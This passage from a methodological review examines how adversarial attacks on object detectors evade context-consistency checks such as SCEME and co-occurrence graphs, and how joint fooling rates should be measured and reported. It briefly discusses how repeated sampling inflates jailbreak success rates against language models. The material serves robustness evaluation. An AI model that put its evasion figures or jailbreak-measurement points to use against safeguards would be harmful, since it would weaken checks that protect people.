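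| Attack on the detector | 0.04 | 7.1 | 0.10 |
| Attack on both models | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Attack on both models that allows for the check | 1.2 | 2.7 | 0.52 |

As in *ADC*, the attack that took the check into account did slightly less damage and looked more consistent. But the check detected the attack much better than in *ADC*, with an AUC of 0.95 even when the attack put the most weight on consistency. One reason may be that the attack was designed to ruin the entire output of two models, and it is hard to make two ruined outputs agree. The experiment has no attacked object and no target label, so these figures can't be used to calculate a joint fooling rate.

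If a paper reports only how many attacks a check catches, readers can sometimes work out an upper limit on the joint rate, the share of attacks that both succeed and pass the check. The average detection rate in *VOGUES*, for example, implies a joint rate of at most about 3.2%. That is very low, but it comes from the main tests, and *VOGUES* reports separate results for attacks designed to evade the check. The plain attack in *ADC* also had a fairly low joint rate, but for mislabelling on VOC the rate rose about fourfold once the attack took SCEME into account.

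Recent joint rates are easier to find for image classifiers than for object detectors. The table gives the JOINT@5 rates from *TriScore* for an attack that ignores the check and for the most successful version of an attack that takes the check into account.

| Classifier | Attack ignores the check | Attack allows for the check |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 77.0% | 96.0% |
| RegNet | 44.7% | 97.2% |
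| ViT-B/16 | 33.2% | 86.5% |
| Swin-T | 16.3% | 99.3% |

The ranking of the defended systems changes here. Swin-T looks by far the safest against the attack that ignores the check, but it is the most vulnerable to the attack that accounts for it. Putting more weight on evasion didn't always help the attacker. At the highest weight, the joint rate fell to between 15% and 24%, presumably because the alterations no longer fooled the classifier often enough.

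A check-aware attack doesn't always succeed, even with full access. Yun and colleagues tested one component of their image-classifier defence on its own, at a false alarm rate of 5%. Robust accuracy was 21% to 23%, which means the joint success rate was 77% to 79%. Adding a second component reduced the joint success rate to below 7%.

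## How much of a joint fooling rate is decided by the check?

The joint fooling rate for the same attacks can vary widely, depending on which check the system uses and how strict its threshold is. Li and colleagues gathered 1,000 altered stop signs from COCO, all of which Faster R-CNN misread, and measured how many each check caught at five false alarm rates. SCEME caught 54% at a false alarm rate of 0.1%, 74% at 1% and 93% at 10%. The attacks it missed both fooled the detector and passed the check, so the joint rates are 46%, 26% and 7%. The table also includes Feature Squeeze, which ignores context, and a version of SCEME that used only the appearance description.

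| False alarm rate | Joint rate, Feature Squeeze | Joint rate, SCEME with appearance only | Joint rate, full SCEME |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100% | 67% | 46% |
| 0.5% | 100% | 48% | 33% |
| 1% | 100% | 36% | 26% |
| 5% | 97% | 17% | 11% |
| 10% | 92% | 9% | 7% |

The threshold also changes how useful context appears to be. Adding context to SCEME lowers the joint rate by 21 points at a false alarm rate of 0.1% but by only 2 points at 10%, so a researcher who tested only at 10% might conclude that context hardly matters.

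These joint rates are higher than an ordinary experiment would give, because Li and colleagues started with signs the detector had already misread. If only 80% of attempts had fooled the detector, the 46% joint rate would fall to 37%. The rates also count every misreading as the attacker's target label.

### False alarms per region and per picture

Li and colleagues counted false alarms by region, while Yin and colleagues counted them by picture when they set SCEME to flag 10% of unaltered pictures in *ADC*. The difference is large because SCEME examines hundreds of regions in a picture, and one suspicious region is enough to flag the whole picture. Suppose a picture has 300 regions, each with an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one is

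1 − 0.999³⁰⁰ = 26%

If the check flagged 1% of normal regions, it would flag 95% of normal pictures. Even a threshold that sounds strict could flag a quarter of them.

Real regions are not independent, because many of them cover the same object and all of them draw on the same scene, so false alarms probably cluster in a few pictures. With 300 regions per picture, a false alarm rate of 0.1% per region could mean anywhere from 0.1% per picture, if all the regions in a picture always gave the same result, to 30% per picture, if no picture ever had more than one false alarm.

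A 10% false alarm rate is per region in the stop-sign test but per picture in the COCO test. With 300 independent regions in a picture, flagging 10% of pictures would require a rate of only 0.035% per region, which is below the lowest setting in the stop-sign test. At their respective 10% settings, SCEME missed 7% of the stop signs and 12% of the plain mislabelling attacks on COCO, but these similar figures don't come from similar thresholds.

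In the stop-sign test, Li and colleagues also counted catches more generously than false alarms. They counted an attack as caught if SCEME flagged any region on the attacked object. If an object has ten regions and SCEME has an independent 15% chance of flagging each, it catches the attack 80% of the time. By the same reasoning, with a false alarm rate of 1% per region, SCEME would flag an unaltered object with ten regions about 10% of the time.

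Whether a threshold is practical depends on how many pictures the system handles. With a false alarm rate of 10% per picture, a check on a car camera that takes 20 pictures a second would raise about 120 false alarms a minute. The lowest joint rates may therefore come from thresholds that would be impractical on the road.

The co-occurrence graph is one of the more lenient checks, since every picture in its training set passes under the basic rule. The strongest single-try attack on Faster R-CNN in the zero-query study, with a budget of 50, had a joint rate of 92.6% on VOC, compared with 80.2% for the check-aware mislabelling attack in *ADC*. The first attack also had a budget five times as large, so we can't tell from these rates which attack is better.

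### Scenes that pass for poor reasons

Passing the graph check can be weak evidence of a consistent scene when there are few labels to compare. Four different labels make six pairs to test, two make one, and a single label makes none. Cai and colleagues attacked only pictures with at least two objects, but the check uses the labels detected in the altered picture, and that list may be shorter or contain the same label several times.

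One example from the zero-query study shows a dog, a sofa, a cat and a person. The attacker wanted the dog reported as a boat and tried to turn the other three into boats too. The detector reported the dog and the sofa as boats and missed the cat and the person. The resulting list contained only one label, so it passed the check automatically because there were no pairs of labels to test. The attack counted as a success, which was correct under the study's definition.

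A different attack on the same picture turned the sofa into a boat, left the person's label unchanged and made the dog and the cat disappear. The list of person and boat also passed the check, but the attack counted as a failure because the dog, the attacked object, was missing. Losing the attacked object makes the attack fail, but losing any other object can only make it easier for the list to pass. The researchers saw objects vanish more often at small budgets, so automatic passes may be more common there.

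Detectors also miss objects for reasons unrelated to attacks. *ContextShift* (2026) changed the surroundings of objects in COCO pictures and tested detectors of several designs. When the background didn't suit the objects, the detectors missed more of them and reported fewer objects overall, while the number of false detections stayed fairly steady or fell. An attack that makes the surroundings look odd to the detector might also reduce the number of objects reported. This could work against the attacker if the attacked object is among those missed.

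The results for random labels suggest how easily a scene can pass the graph check. Cai and colleagues note that some random lists are consistent by accident. On COCO with Faster R-CNN, the attack with random labels had a joint rate of 55.2% at a budget of 50, so at least that share of its scenes passed the check. On VOC, at least 34.0% passed. This may be because COCO has more images and more objects per image, so more of its labels have appeared together at least once. Under the basic rule, two labels stay linked once they have shared a picture, so more training data can only make the check easier to pass.

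SCEME examines more than the list, but it can also accept scenes that a person would reject. In one example from *ADC*, the attacker wanted the detector to report a car as a TV monitor. The detector also reported a table in the car park, which made the monitor seem less out of place. In another, it reported a car as a bicycle with a person on top. In both examples, the false labels were consistent with each other but not with the photograph.

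### When the attacker and the system share a context model

In the zero-query study, the attacker planned with the same co-occurrence graph that the system used for its check. Cai and colleagues call this a limitation and say it is "rarely the case" in practice. A real attacker may have different pictures and a partly different set of labels, and so a similar but not identical graph. Cai and colleagues suggest that future work introduce such differences and measure how the fooling rate changes.

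Even small differences between the attacker's graph and the system's could change the joint rate. Suppose each link in the attacker's graph has an independent 5% chance of being absent from the system's graph. A scene with four labels needs six links, one for each pair, and the chance that the system has all six is 0.95⁶, or 74%. A joint rate of 90% would then fall to about 66%, although the detector and the altered pictures are the same. A scene with two labels needs only one link, so its rate would fall to about 86%.

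The VOC tests also limited the labels the check could use. The detectors had learned COCO's 80 labels, but the researchers kept only detections with one of VOC's 20. A system that kept all 80 might also report a bench or a traffic light, and each extra label could clash with the false one.

In the grey-box test in *ADC*, the attacker had only copies of the detector and SCEME, which differed slightly from the originals. The joint rate for mislabelling on COCO fell by nine points, entirely because target success against the detector dropped from 86.90% to 76.25%. The bypass rate stayed near 84%, so the copy of SCEME was about as useful to the attacker as the original.

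However, both sides used the same design, the same labels and pictures from the same source. An attacker who prepares for one kind of context may do much worse against another. For example, SCEME missed a bird reported as a boat, but SCENE-BERT caught it. Cai and colleagues also list this as an open question, giving the example of an attacker who relies on label pairs while the system learns context from pixels.

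### Does a plausible error do less harm?

Yin and colleagues argue that false labels that fit the scene do less harm than other false labels. They contrast a bus reported as a car with a speed limit sign in the middle of a road reported as a stop sign, which they say could be disastrous. If false labels that fit the scene were mostly harmless, attacks that pass the check would matter less than their joint rate suggests.

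The argument works best for similar objects that share surroundings. Buses and cars use the same roads, and a driver has to avoid both. But a co-occurrence graph links objects that appear together, which are often very different. People and cars appear together in many street scenes, so a pedestrian reported as a car would easily pass the check, even though a driver should expect the two to move differently.

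Whether a label fits and whether it changes the right response are separate questions, as these invented street examples show:

| Error | Does the false label fit? | Should a car respond differently? |
|---|---|---|
| Bus reported as a car | yes | hardly |
| Pedestrian reported as a car | yes | yes |
| 25 mph sign reported as a 55 mph sign | yes | yes |
| Parked car reported as a boat | no | hardly |
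| Stop sign at a junction reported as a speed limit sign | no | yes |

A consistency check might flag the parked car but pass the wrong speed limit, which is the more dangerous error, so its result can't replace an assessment of harm.

Missing objects are an even clearer problem. A street looks normal with or without a pedestrian, but Cao and colleagues argue that a single undetected pedestrian can raise safety concerns. In the example with the two boats, the check accepted a scene from which a person had disappeared. Yin and colleagues recommend using context checks alongside methods that examine individual objects or look for missing ones. That recommendation is easier to defend than the claim that consistent errors are mild.

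### From one picture to a moving car

A false label in one picture may not affect a moving car, because its camera records the same object many times. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) found that researchers had mostly used the detector's errors in single frames to judge attacks meant to hide objects. They had not tested the tracking, planning and control systems that use the detections to drive the car.

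Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested three published attacks meant to hide stop signs and 25 mph signs from the sign-recognition systems of four production cars. They ran each of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack version three times. Two combinations worked every time, both on stop signs and on the same car, and the other 28 never worked. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers' tests on unfamiliar detectors.

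They suggest that memory is a major reason. Three of the four cars remembered a sign after one second in view, even when the researchers then hid it for a minute, and forgot it only after driving past the spot. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every moment when the car could register it. An attack that makes a false sign appear has to work only once. If there are m such moments and the attack has an independent chance x of working at each, then

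hiding success = xᵐ

appearing success = 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ

With x at 50% and five moments, the hiding attack succeeds 3% of the time and the appearing attack 97%.

Wang and colleagues applied a fuller version of this model to the three hiding attacks, with full access to the detector. The success rates fell from 56.8% to 6.6%, from 87.1% to 45.1% and from 47.5% to 5.2%. The paper that proposed the second attack also proposed an appearing attack. Measured frame by frame, the appearing attack succeeded only about a third as often as the hiding attack, but with memory included it succeeded 87.6% of the time, nearly twice the hiding attack's 45.1%.

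Memory can't explain all the failed attacks on real cars, though. The one car without memory resisted all six attack versions, and the only car that any attack fooled had it. The formulas may also overestimate how hard hiding is. If an attack that works at one moment usually works at the next, its chance of working at all m moments is higher than xᵐ.

Wang and colleagues explain how a car's memory could affect mislabelling attacks, though they didn't test such attacks. Suppose the detector misreads a speed limit sign from far away and reads it correctly from nearby. The attack succeeds if the car keeps its first reading and fails if a later reading replaces it. A joint fooling rate based on single pictures would be the same in both cases.

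Even when the false label lasts, the car may not act on it. In *Dynamic Deception*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) simulated pedestrians whose clothes carried a pattern meant to make a driving model report a stop sign. With one standing pedestrian, the pattern raised the average number of stop-sign reports per run from 10.1 to 18.2, but in ten runs these reports never brought the car to a full stop. Two standing pedestrians didn't stop it either, but two walking pedestrians, who stayed in view longer, stopped it in 5 of 10 runs.

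The controls make that last result harder to interpret. The attack pattern was hidden in a picture of a flower, and the same flower without the pattern stopped the car in 3 of 10 runs. Plain clothes did so in 1 of 10. With so few runs, the difference between 5 stops with the pattern and 3 without it could easily be chance. The gap was far larger on the surrogate detector, where the pattern succeeded 32.57% of the time and the flower alone 0.66%.

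The choice of driving model also mattered. Of the models that Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues evaluated for the experiment, only one responded to stop signs as the law requires. With the others, even a successful false stop sign might not have changed how the vehicle drove.

Some attacks work on real cars. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports a 97% success rate for fake signs on commercial sign-recognition systems, with ten drives past the sign in each scenario. This fits the memory model, in which a false sign needs to register only once. Success meant the sign appeared on the car's display, so the result doesn't show whether the car would have changed its speed.

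Several recent studies measure how long an attack lasts. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (2026) takes 8 to 12 frames from each approach and measures the longest unbroken run of successes, because a system that compares frames might filter out isolated errors. Over 12 frames, an attack that succeeds six times in a row has the same average as one that succeeds in every second frame, but a longer unbroken run. *ReasonBreak* (2026) compares each drive with an unaltered one and subtracts the deviation that occurs anyway. It counts an attack as successful only if the remaining deviation, averaged over several consecutive steps, exceeds a set limit.

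*AD²* (2026) scores the whole drive by multiplying the percentage of the route completed by a penalty factor for infractions. If a car finishes 80% of its route with a penalty factor of 0.7, its score is 56. Like mAP, this score measures how much damage an attack did but not whether the attacker got the false label they wanted.

Checking more frames also gives a consistency check more chances to raise a flag, but this helps only if it flags attacks more often than normal pictures. In *ADC*, SCEME passed 90.51% of the successful check-aware mislabelling attacks on VOC and 90% of unaltered pictures. Over ten independent frames, such an attack would have a 37% chance of never being flagged, while a normal video would have a 35% chance of avoiding a false alarm.

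## What must be reported before two fooling rates can be compared?

In the zero-query study, Cai and colleagues report joint fooling rates of 51.2% and 61.8% for two attacks on the detector RetinaNet. Both attacks used the same 500 VOC pictures and a perturbation budget of 50, but the first had one attempt at each picture and the second had up to six. The higher rate alone therefore doesn't show that the second attack is stronger.

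Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, set two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The two rates must estimate quantities that can meaningfully be compared, and each experiment must measure its quantity accurately. The paper is about jailbreaks, which get a language model to comply with requests it should refuse, but the conditions apply more widely. A medical trial that compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one would fail the first condition, however many patients took part.

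### All attempts, or only pictures the detector first read correctly?

Yin and colleagues divide the number of successful attacks by all attempts, as do Cai and colleagues. Other researchers count only attacks on pictures that the model got right before the attack. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026), which tests models that spot manipulated images, calls this second method standard practice.

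The choice matters most when the model makes many errors on unaltered pictures. At an IoU of 0.5, the four detectors in the zero-query study had an mAP of about 78% to 79% on VOC, but only 35% to 46% on COCO. The low COCO scores mean that the detectors often missed objects, mislabelled them or reported false ones, although mAP isn't the share of objects found. On COCO, the tested detector may therefore have missed or mislabelled some of the attacked objects even before the attack.

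An invented example shows that the denominator can even reverse a ranking:

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked pictures | 500 | 500 |
| Attacked object read correctly beforehand | 300 | 450 |
| Joint successes among those pictures | 165 | 225 |
| Joint successes among the others | 15 | 5 |
| Joint rate, all attempts | 36% | 46% |
| Joint rate, only pictures first read correctly | 55% | 50% |

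Detector B looks more vulnerable when we count all attempts, but detector A looks more vulnerable when we count only the pictures each detector read correctly. The rate over all attempts measures how often an attacker can expect to succeed. The rate over correctly read pictures measures how well a detector keeps detecting an object it had already recognized.

*A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* uses a stricter filter. It tests patches meant to hide a person from a model. Even a plain gray square could hide someone by covering them, so the paper counts only pictures in which the model still detects the person behind a gray square the same size as the patch. For InternVL3-2B, a small vision-language model, only 305 of 999 street pictures qualified. The patch fooled the model in 35.4% of those, or about 108 pictures.

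Each model in that test has its own set of qualifying pictures, so two models' rates can come from quite different scenes. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, avoid this by keeping only the inputs that every compared system initially gets right. The common set is smaller, though, and probably leans towards easy pictures. If three detectors each get 70% of the pictures right, and their errors are independent, only 0.7³, or 34%, of the pictures remain.

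The most useful report of a joint rate gives it both over all attempts and over only the pictures that the detector labeled correctly and the consistency check didn't flag.

### Which pictures, and which target labels?

Yin and colleagues found that their joint rate on COCO tended to fall as pictures contained more objects, so the mix of pictures alone can change a study's result. Suppose an attack has a joint rate of 80% on pictures with two or three objects and 50% on pictures with four to six. A study with 400 of the simpler pictures and 100 of the crowded ones would report 74%. A study with the proportions reversed would report 56% for the same attack. Readers could correct for this if both studies gave the rate for each number of objects.

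The choice of target label can make it easier both to produce that label and to keep the scene consistent. Cai and colleagues expected some label changes to succeed more often than others, even with full access to the detector, so they estimated how often an attack could change an object from each label to each other label. Some labels also pass the consistency check more easily. In a co-occurrence graph, a label linked to all the others can never cause a rejection. If "person" is such a label, an experimenter who always chose it as the target would get a misleadingly high joint rate.

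Bryniarski and colleagues draw the target at random from all the incorrect labels. For object detectors, it seems better to draw only from labels absent from the picture, as Cai and colleagues did in their earlier transfer study, so that a real object nearby can't supply the target label. Publishing the target drawn for each object would let other researchers test a rival attack on the same pairs.

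### How many attempts did the attacker have?

The zero-query study's multi-attempt attack starts by changing only the attacked object and any that overlap it closely. After each failed attempt, it changes one more object. Its scores are cumulative, so a picture counts as a success if any attempt so far has worked. The table shows joint rates on VOC at a budget of 50.

| Attempts allowed | Faster R-CNN | RetinaNet |
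|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 29.8% |
| 2 | 64.4% | 35.8% |
| 3 | 77.6% | 48.0% |
| 4 | 86.8% | 55.4% |
| 5 | 91.6% | 60.0% |
| 6 | 95.0% | 61.8% |
| Best single-attempt attack | 92.6% | 51.2% |

When each attack gets one attempt, the single-attempt attack's fooling rate on RetinaNet is more than 21 points higher. It is still higher when the other attack gets three attempts, but not when the other attack gets four. A reader who saw only the last two rows could easily conclude that the single-attempt attack was the weaker method.

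We can't calculate the rate for six attempts from the rate for one. On RetinaNet, six independent attempts would have reached 88%, but the table reports 61.8%, so on some pictures every attempt seems to fail. The method also limits the number of queries to the number of objects in the picture, so only the most crowded pictures allow all six attempts.

Chouldechova and colleagues found a more extreme mismatch in a published comparison of two jailbreaks, with success rates of 89% and 31%. The 89% came from sampling 392 responses to each prompt and judging the most promising one, while the 31% came from judging a single response to each prompt. If each response had an independent 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 would succeed 98% of the time.

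As a baseline, they then sent each plain harmful request 50 times without a jailbreak. For 83% of the requests, at least one response from one version of Llama 2 counted as a success. The best of 17 jailbreaks in another study, which also allowed about 50 attempts, had reached 88%. The two studies judged success with different systems, so the five-point gap is only a rough guide, but repetition may explain most of the jailbreak's apparent power.

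The zero-query study lacks a similar baseline. Its random-label attack had only one attempt, so we can't tell how much of the rise from 29.8% to 61.8% came from choosing labels that fit the scene and how much came from trying again. Testing random labels with the same number of attempts would have separated the two effects.

Papers also need to define an attempt. *Agent-OBJ* (2026) tests objects designed to fool two detectors at once and counts every call to either detector from every viewpoint. One design seen from eight viewpoints would use 16 calls, which another researcher might count as a single attempt. The paper's "joint" success rate measures how often both detectors failed and doesn't involve a consistency check.

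### Budget, surrogate and knowledge of the check

The best single-attempt attack on RetinaNet had a joint rate of 51.2% at a budget of 50 but 23.2% at a budget of 10. The rate also depended on the surrogate detector. When Cai and colleagues prepared the attack on Libra R-CNN instead of Faster R-CNN and still tested it on RetinaNet, the rate at a budget of 50 fell from 51.2% to 34.2%.

How an experimenter stores the images can also affect the fooling rate. In the zero-query study, light JPEG compression (a quality setting of 95) lowered the rate on RetinaNet from 51.2% to 42.8% at a budget of 50, and from 23.2% to 15.6% at a budget of 10.

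A large budget can also change what a success means. Wang and colleagues, who studied attacks that carry over from one model to another, warn that at a budget of 16 an untargeted attack may succeed only because it has damaged the picture. They therefore recommend a budget of 4 for untargeted attacks but accept 16 for targeted ones, because general damage is unlikely to produce one particular label. At a budget of 4, most targeted attacks in their tests almost never carried over.

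The largest perturbation budget in the zero-query study is about three times the one that Wang and colleagues are concerned about. Requiring a particular target label offers some protection against counting image damage as a successful attack, but requiring a consistent scene may not. When the image is damaged, the detector can miss objects, which leaves fewer labels to conflict with the false one.

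*Corrupting Attention* (2026) fits this information into its comparison table, which lists each attack's perturbation budget, its number of optimization steps, and whether the attacker prepared it on a surrogate or on the tested detector. The table shows that the paper's own attack and its closest rival, AFOG, used the same budget and number of steps, which makes the roughly fourfold difference in mAP easier to trust.

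For systems with a check, the report must also include what the attacker knew about it. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, distinguish an attacker who is unaware of the check, one who knows everything about it, and one who knows its type and how it was trained but lacks access to the trained check. The experiments in *ADC* roughly follow this scheme, and the joint rate for mislabelling on VOC was about four times as high when the attack took the check into account.

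An attack designed with knowledge of the check can still use that knowledge badly. Carlini and Wagner's first attempt to get past one check failed, and the check still caught 60% of their attacks. A redesigned attack succeeded 98% of the time. Bryniarski and colleagues tested another defence, whose designers had reported that attacks succeeded 2% of the time at a false alarm rate of 5%. With the same limit on the alteration, their new attack succeeded every time. A low joint rate may therefore reflect a good check or a weak attack, so readers need to know how hard the experimenters tried to beat the check.

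### How strict was the check?

Carlini and Wagner advise researchers to report both the share of attacks that a check catches and its false alarm rate, because a useless check can have the same overall accuracy as a practical one. If half the test pictures are altered, a check that catches 20% of the attacks and raises no false alarms is right 60% of the time. A check that catches 90% of the attacks but flags 70% of normal pictures is also right 60% of the time, but only the first would be practical in most systems.

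To make papers comparable, they suggest reporting at least the share of attacks caught at a 1% false alarm rate, and preferably a full ROC curve. Experimenters can do the same for a joint rate by setting the check to flag 1% of unaltered pictures, reporting the joint rate, and then repeating the calculation at other settings. The basic co-occurrence graph gives only one point on the curve, but raising its threshold, η, gives others.

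Reporting success rates at a single false alarm rate may not be enough to compare two attacks. At a false alarm rate of 5%, two attacks from Bryniarski and colleagues had success rates of 100% and 99.8%. At 50%, the rates were 93% and 50.5%, which shows that the first attack was much harder to detect than the second.

A rate of 1% also has to be measured on enough unaltered pictures. If a check flags 5 of 500, the measured rate is 1%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.4% to 2.3%. Two studies that both report 1% could therefore be using checks that differ severalfold in strictness.

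### How large must a gap be?

Even when two experiments match in every respect, a gap may come from the luck of which pictures the researchers drew. On RetinaNet at a budget of 50, the attack that chose the fitting labels most likely to succeed had a joint rate of 51.2%, and the attack that picked fitting labels at random had 46.6%. If the two rates came from separate samples, the 95% confidence interval for the gap would be:

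(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

With p₁ = 0.512, p₂ = 0.466 and n = 500, the gap is 4.6 points and the interval runs from −1.6 to 10.8, so the data are compatible with no difference. The attack with random labels had a joint rate of 29.0%, which is 22.2 points below p₁. The interval for that gap runs from 16.3 to 28.1, so the difference is clear.

But the samples weren't separate, because Cai and colleagues tried both attacks on the same 500 pictures. Pictures on which both attacks succeed, or both fail, can't tell us which attack is better. Only the disagreements can. Let b be the number of pictures on which only the first attack succeeds, and c the number on which only the second does. The paired interval is:

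(b − c)/n ± 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n

The two rates correspond to 256 and 233 successes, so b − c must be 23. The rates don't reveal b and c themselves. Here are two possibilities:

| Only the first attack succeeds | Only the second succeeds | Gap | Paired 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43 pictures | 20 pictures | 4.6 points | 1.5 to 7.7 |
| 123 pictures | 100 pictures | 4.6 points | −1.2 to 10.4 |

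In the first case the gap is probably real, and in the second it could easily be due to chance. The published percentages are consistent with any total from 23 to 489 disagreements, and the interval excludes zero only if there were fewer than about 140. We would need the result for each picture to tell whether the gap is real.

Testing both attacks in other conditions helps, but less so when every test uses the same pictures. On VOC, the attack with the likeliest labels did at least as well as the other in 39 of 40 comparisons across two surrogates, four tested detectors and five budgets. But all 40 used the same 500 pictures, so a sample that happened to favour one attack could have skewed every comparison.

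*GraphRectify* (2026), which studies checks that flag altered images, extends pairing by giving every method the same test pictures and the same random starting points for the attack. Chance in preparing the attack therefore can't explain a difference between methods.

The interval also depends on whether a study counts pictures or objects. *DETOUR* counts each picture once. When a study counts objects instead, those from one crowded picture share the same lighting, background and neighbouring objects, so they carry less information than the same number of separate pictures. An interval calculated as if they were independent will be too narrow.

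### Errors that a larger sample can't fix

A confidence interval covers only sampling error. It doesn't cover mistakes in deciding which attacks succeeded. Chouldechova and colleagues write α for the true success rate and show what an imperfect judge will report on average:

expected rate = (share of real successes recognized) × α + (share of failures mistaken for successes) × (1 − α)

In their example, two language models have the same true success rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both, but the measured rates average 60% for one model and 46% for the other. This happens if the judge labels 90% of successes and 30% of failures as successes on the first model, but 76% and 16% on the second.

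The matching rule determines whether an attack on an object detector counts as a success. If the IoU threshold is low, the rule may match the attacked object to a box that belongs to its neighbour. This is more likely in COCO's crowded pictures than in VOC's, so the same rule could overstate the fooling rate more on COCO. Checking a sample of the successes by eye would give a rough idea of how often this happens.

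Chouldechova and colleagues add that researchers often can't correct such problems afterwards without very detailed logs. They ran new experiments for their own paper because the existing records were insufficient. For a joint rate, recording each picture's result would allow both later corrections and the paired test.

### What shared benchmarks offer

A benchmark removes many of these differences by fixing the pictures, budget and scoring for everyone. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025) tests 61 object detectors on shared datasets. It scores each detector by its lowest mAP under two standard untargeted attacks and includes the attack conditions in the measure's name. In ℓ∞-ReM₂₀⁸, for example, the 8 is the perturbation budget and the 20 is the number of steps the attack may take.

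Joint rates could use a similar label, provided it makes clear what its number measures. *BadDet+* calls its success rate ASR@50, where the 50 stands for an IoU limit of 0.5. Bryniarski and colleagues use the nearly identical name SR@50 for a success rate at a false alarm rate of 50%.

The same benchmark also shows that a shared budget can be too large to be useful. At a budget of 8, nearly all the segmentation models in the benchmark failed completely, so their scores under attack were too similar to distinguish them. Joint rates close to 0% or 100% for every system would also fail to distinguish the systems.

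In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared 11 patch defences using 94 types of patch and 94,000 pictures. They attribute the lack of fair comparisons in earlier work to inconsistent parameters, attacks and patch positions. NAPGuard was the best defence at locating patches, but attacks succeeded least often against NutNet, which was only average at locating them. This supports reporting a joint rate alongside the share of attacks that a check catches, since a component can do its own job well without protecting the system best.

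In their results, the defences PAD and NutNet had almost the same mean score across all detectors for detecting people under attack (76.1 and 76.5), but PAD's lowest score was 41.0 and NutNet's was 55.8. Because an average can hide such a difference, a paper that averages a joint rate over several attacks should also give the result for the most successful attack.

*A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, from October 2026, compares ordinary detectors with small vision-language models by checking in both cases whether any reported box still matches the person. The result depends heavily on the IoU limit. At 0.5, the patch defeated Qwen3-VL-2B in 20.1% of the qualifying pictures and PaliGemma 2-3B in 55.2%. At 0.9, the figures were 95.6% and 68.6%, so Qwen3-VL-2B now did worse. Qwen3-VL-2B always returned a box, and a stricter limit rejected more of those boxes.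 PaliGemma 2-3B mostly returned no box, which counts as a failure at any limit.

A stricter matching limit makes hiding attacks look more successful because fewer boxes match the person. It makes targeted mislabelling look less successful because the box with the false label has to match the object. No single limit is cautious for both aims, which is another reason for a paper that covers both to report results at more than one.

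The fooling rate for a vision-language model also depends on the wording of the request. The same patch fooled MiniCPM-V 4.6 in 9.2% of pictures with the wording used to prepare the patch, but in 42.7% with a paraphrase. For LFM2.5-VL-3B, one paraphrase lowered the rate from 14.3% to 1.6%. A report on such a model needs to give the exact request with each fooling rate, and preferably results for several wordings.

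None of these three benchmarks measures a joint fooling rate. The detector test in *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* has no target label, Zheng and colleagues study hiding and appearing attacks, and the October 2026 framework covers only hiding attacks. Researchers could extend any of them with a set of attacked objects, target labels and a fixed consistency check.

### A reporting table

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) gives a checklist for tests of defences but warns that its items are "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation. The same is true of the table below, so a study could fill in every row and still use a weak attack.

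The figures come from an invented study of targeted mislabelling. "Established" means published advice or common practice supports the item. "Inferred" means the item follows from the problems with joint rates described here, but no published guideline supports it.

| What to report | Invented study | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures | 500 from VOC, with two to six objects each | established |
| Target labels | random, from labels absent from the picture | random choice established, absence inferred |
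| Matching rule | IoU above 0.5 (the joint rate is 45.2% with a limit of 0.3) | established |
| Detectors and budget | prepared on Faster R-CNN, tested on RetinaNet, budget of 8 | established |
| Check and attacker's knowledge | SCENE-BERT; the attacker trained a separate copy | established |
| Attack that ignores the check | joint rate of 14.0% | established |
| Attempts | one, without feedback (up to three attempts give 53.0%) | established |
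| Same pictures before the attack | attacked object read correctly in 430; check passes 425 of those | first count established, second inferred |
| Target success, scene passes | 210 | inferred |
| Target success, scene flagged | 60 | inferred |
| No target success, scene passes | 205 | inferred |
| No target success, scene flagged | 25 | inferred |
| Joint rate, all attempts | 210 of 500, or 42.0% (95% interval 37.7% to 46.3%) | interval established |
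| Joint rate, pictures first read correctly and passed | 190 of 425, or 44.7% | inferred |
| Joint rate at other false alarm rates per picture | 50.4% at 0.1%, 42.0% at 1%, 30.0% at 5%, 22.0% at 10% | established for checks, inferred for joint rates |
| Joint rate by number of objects | 50.0% with two, 38.9% with three or four, 25.0% with five or six | inferred |
| Other objects lost | in 48 of the 210 joint successes; in 18 of them only one object remains | inferred |
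| Attacked object when the target label fails | true label in 140 cases, another wrong label in 35, missing in 55 | inferred |
| Rival attack on the same pictures | 37.0%; only the new attack succeeds on 55 pictures, only the rival on 30 | established |
| Paired gap | 5.0 points (95% interval 1.4 to 8.6) | established |

The four outcome counts use the 1% false alarm setting, with thresholds set on 10,000 other unaltered pictures. Readers who don't accept a scene with only one remaining object as consistent can use the row on lost objects to subtract those 18 cases, which lowers the joint rate from 42.0% to 38.4%.

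Much of the table could come from one file with a row for every attempt, listing the picture, the attacked object, the target label, the detector's detections before and after the attack, and the check's score. Other researchers could then apply a different IoU limit, false alarm rate or denominator, and run a paired test against their own attack. The file wouldn't need to include the altered pictures, so publishing it wouldn't give anyone a working attack.
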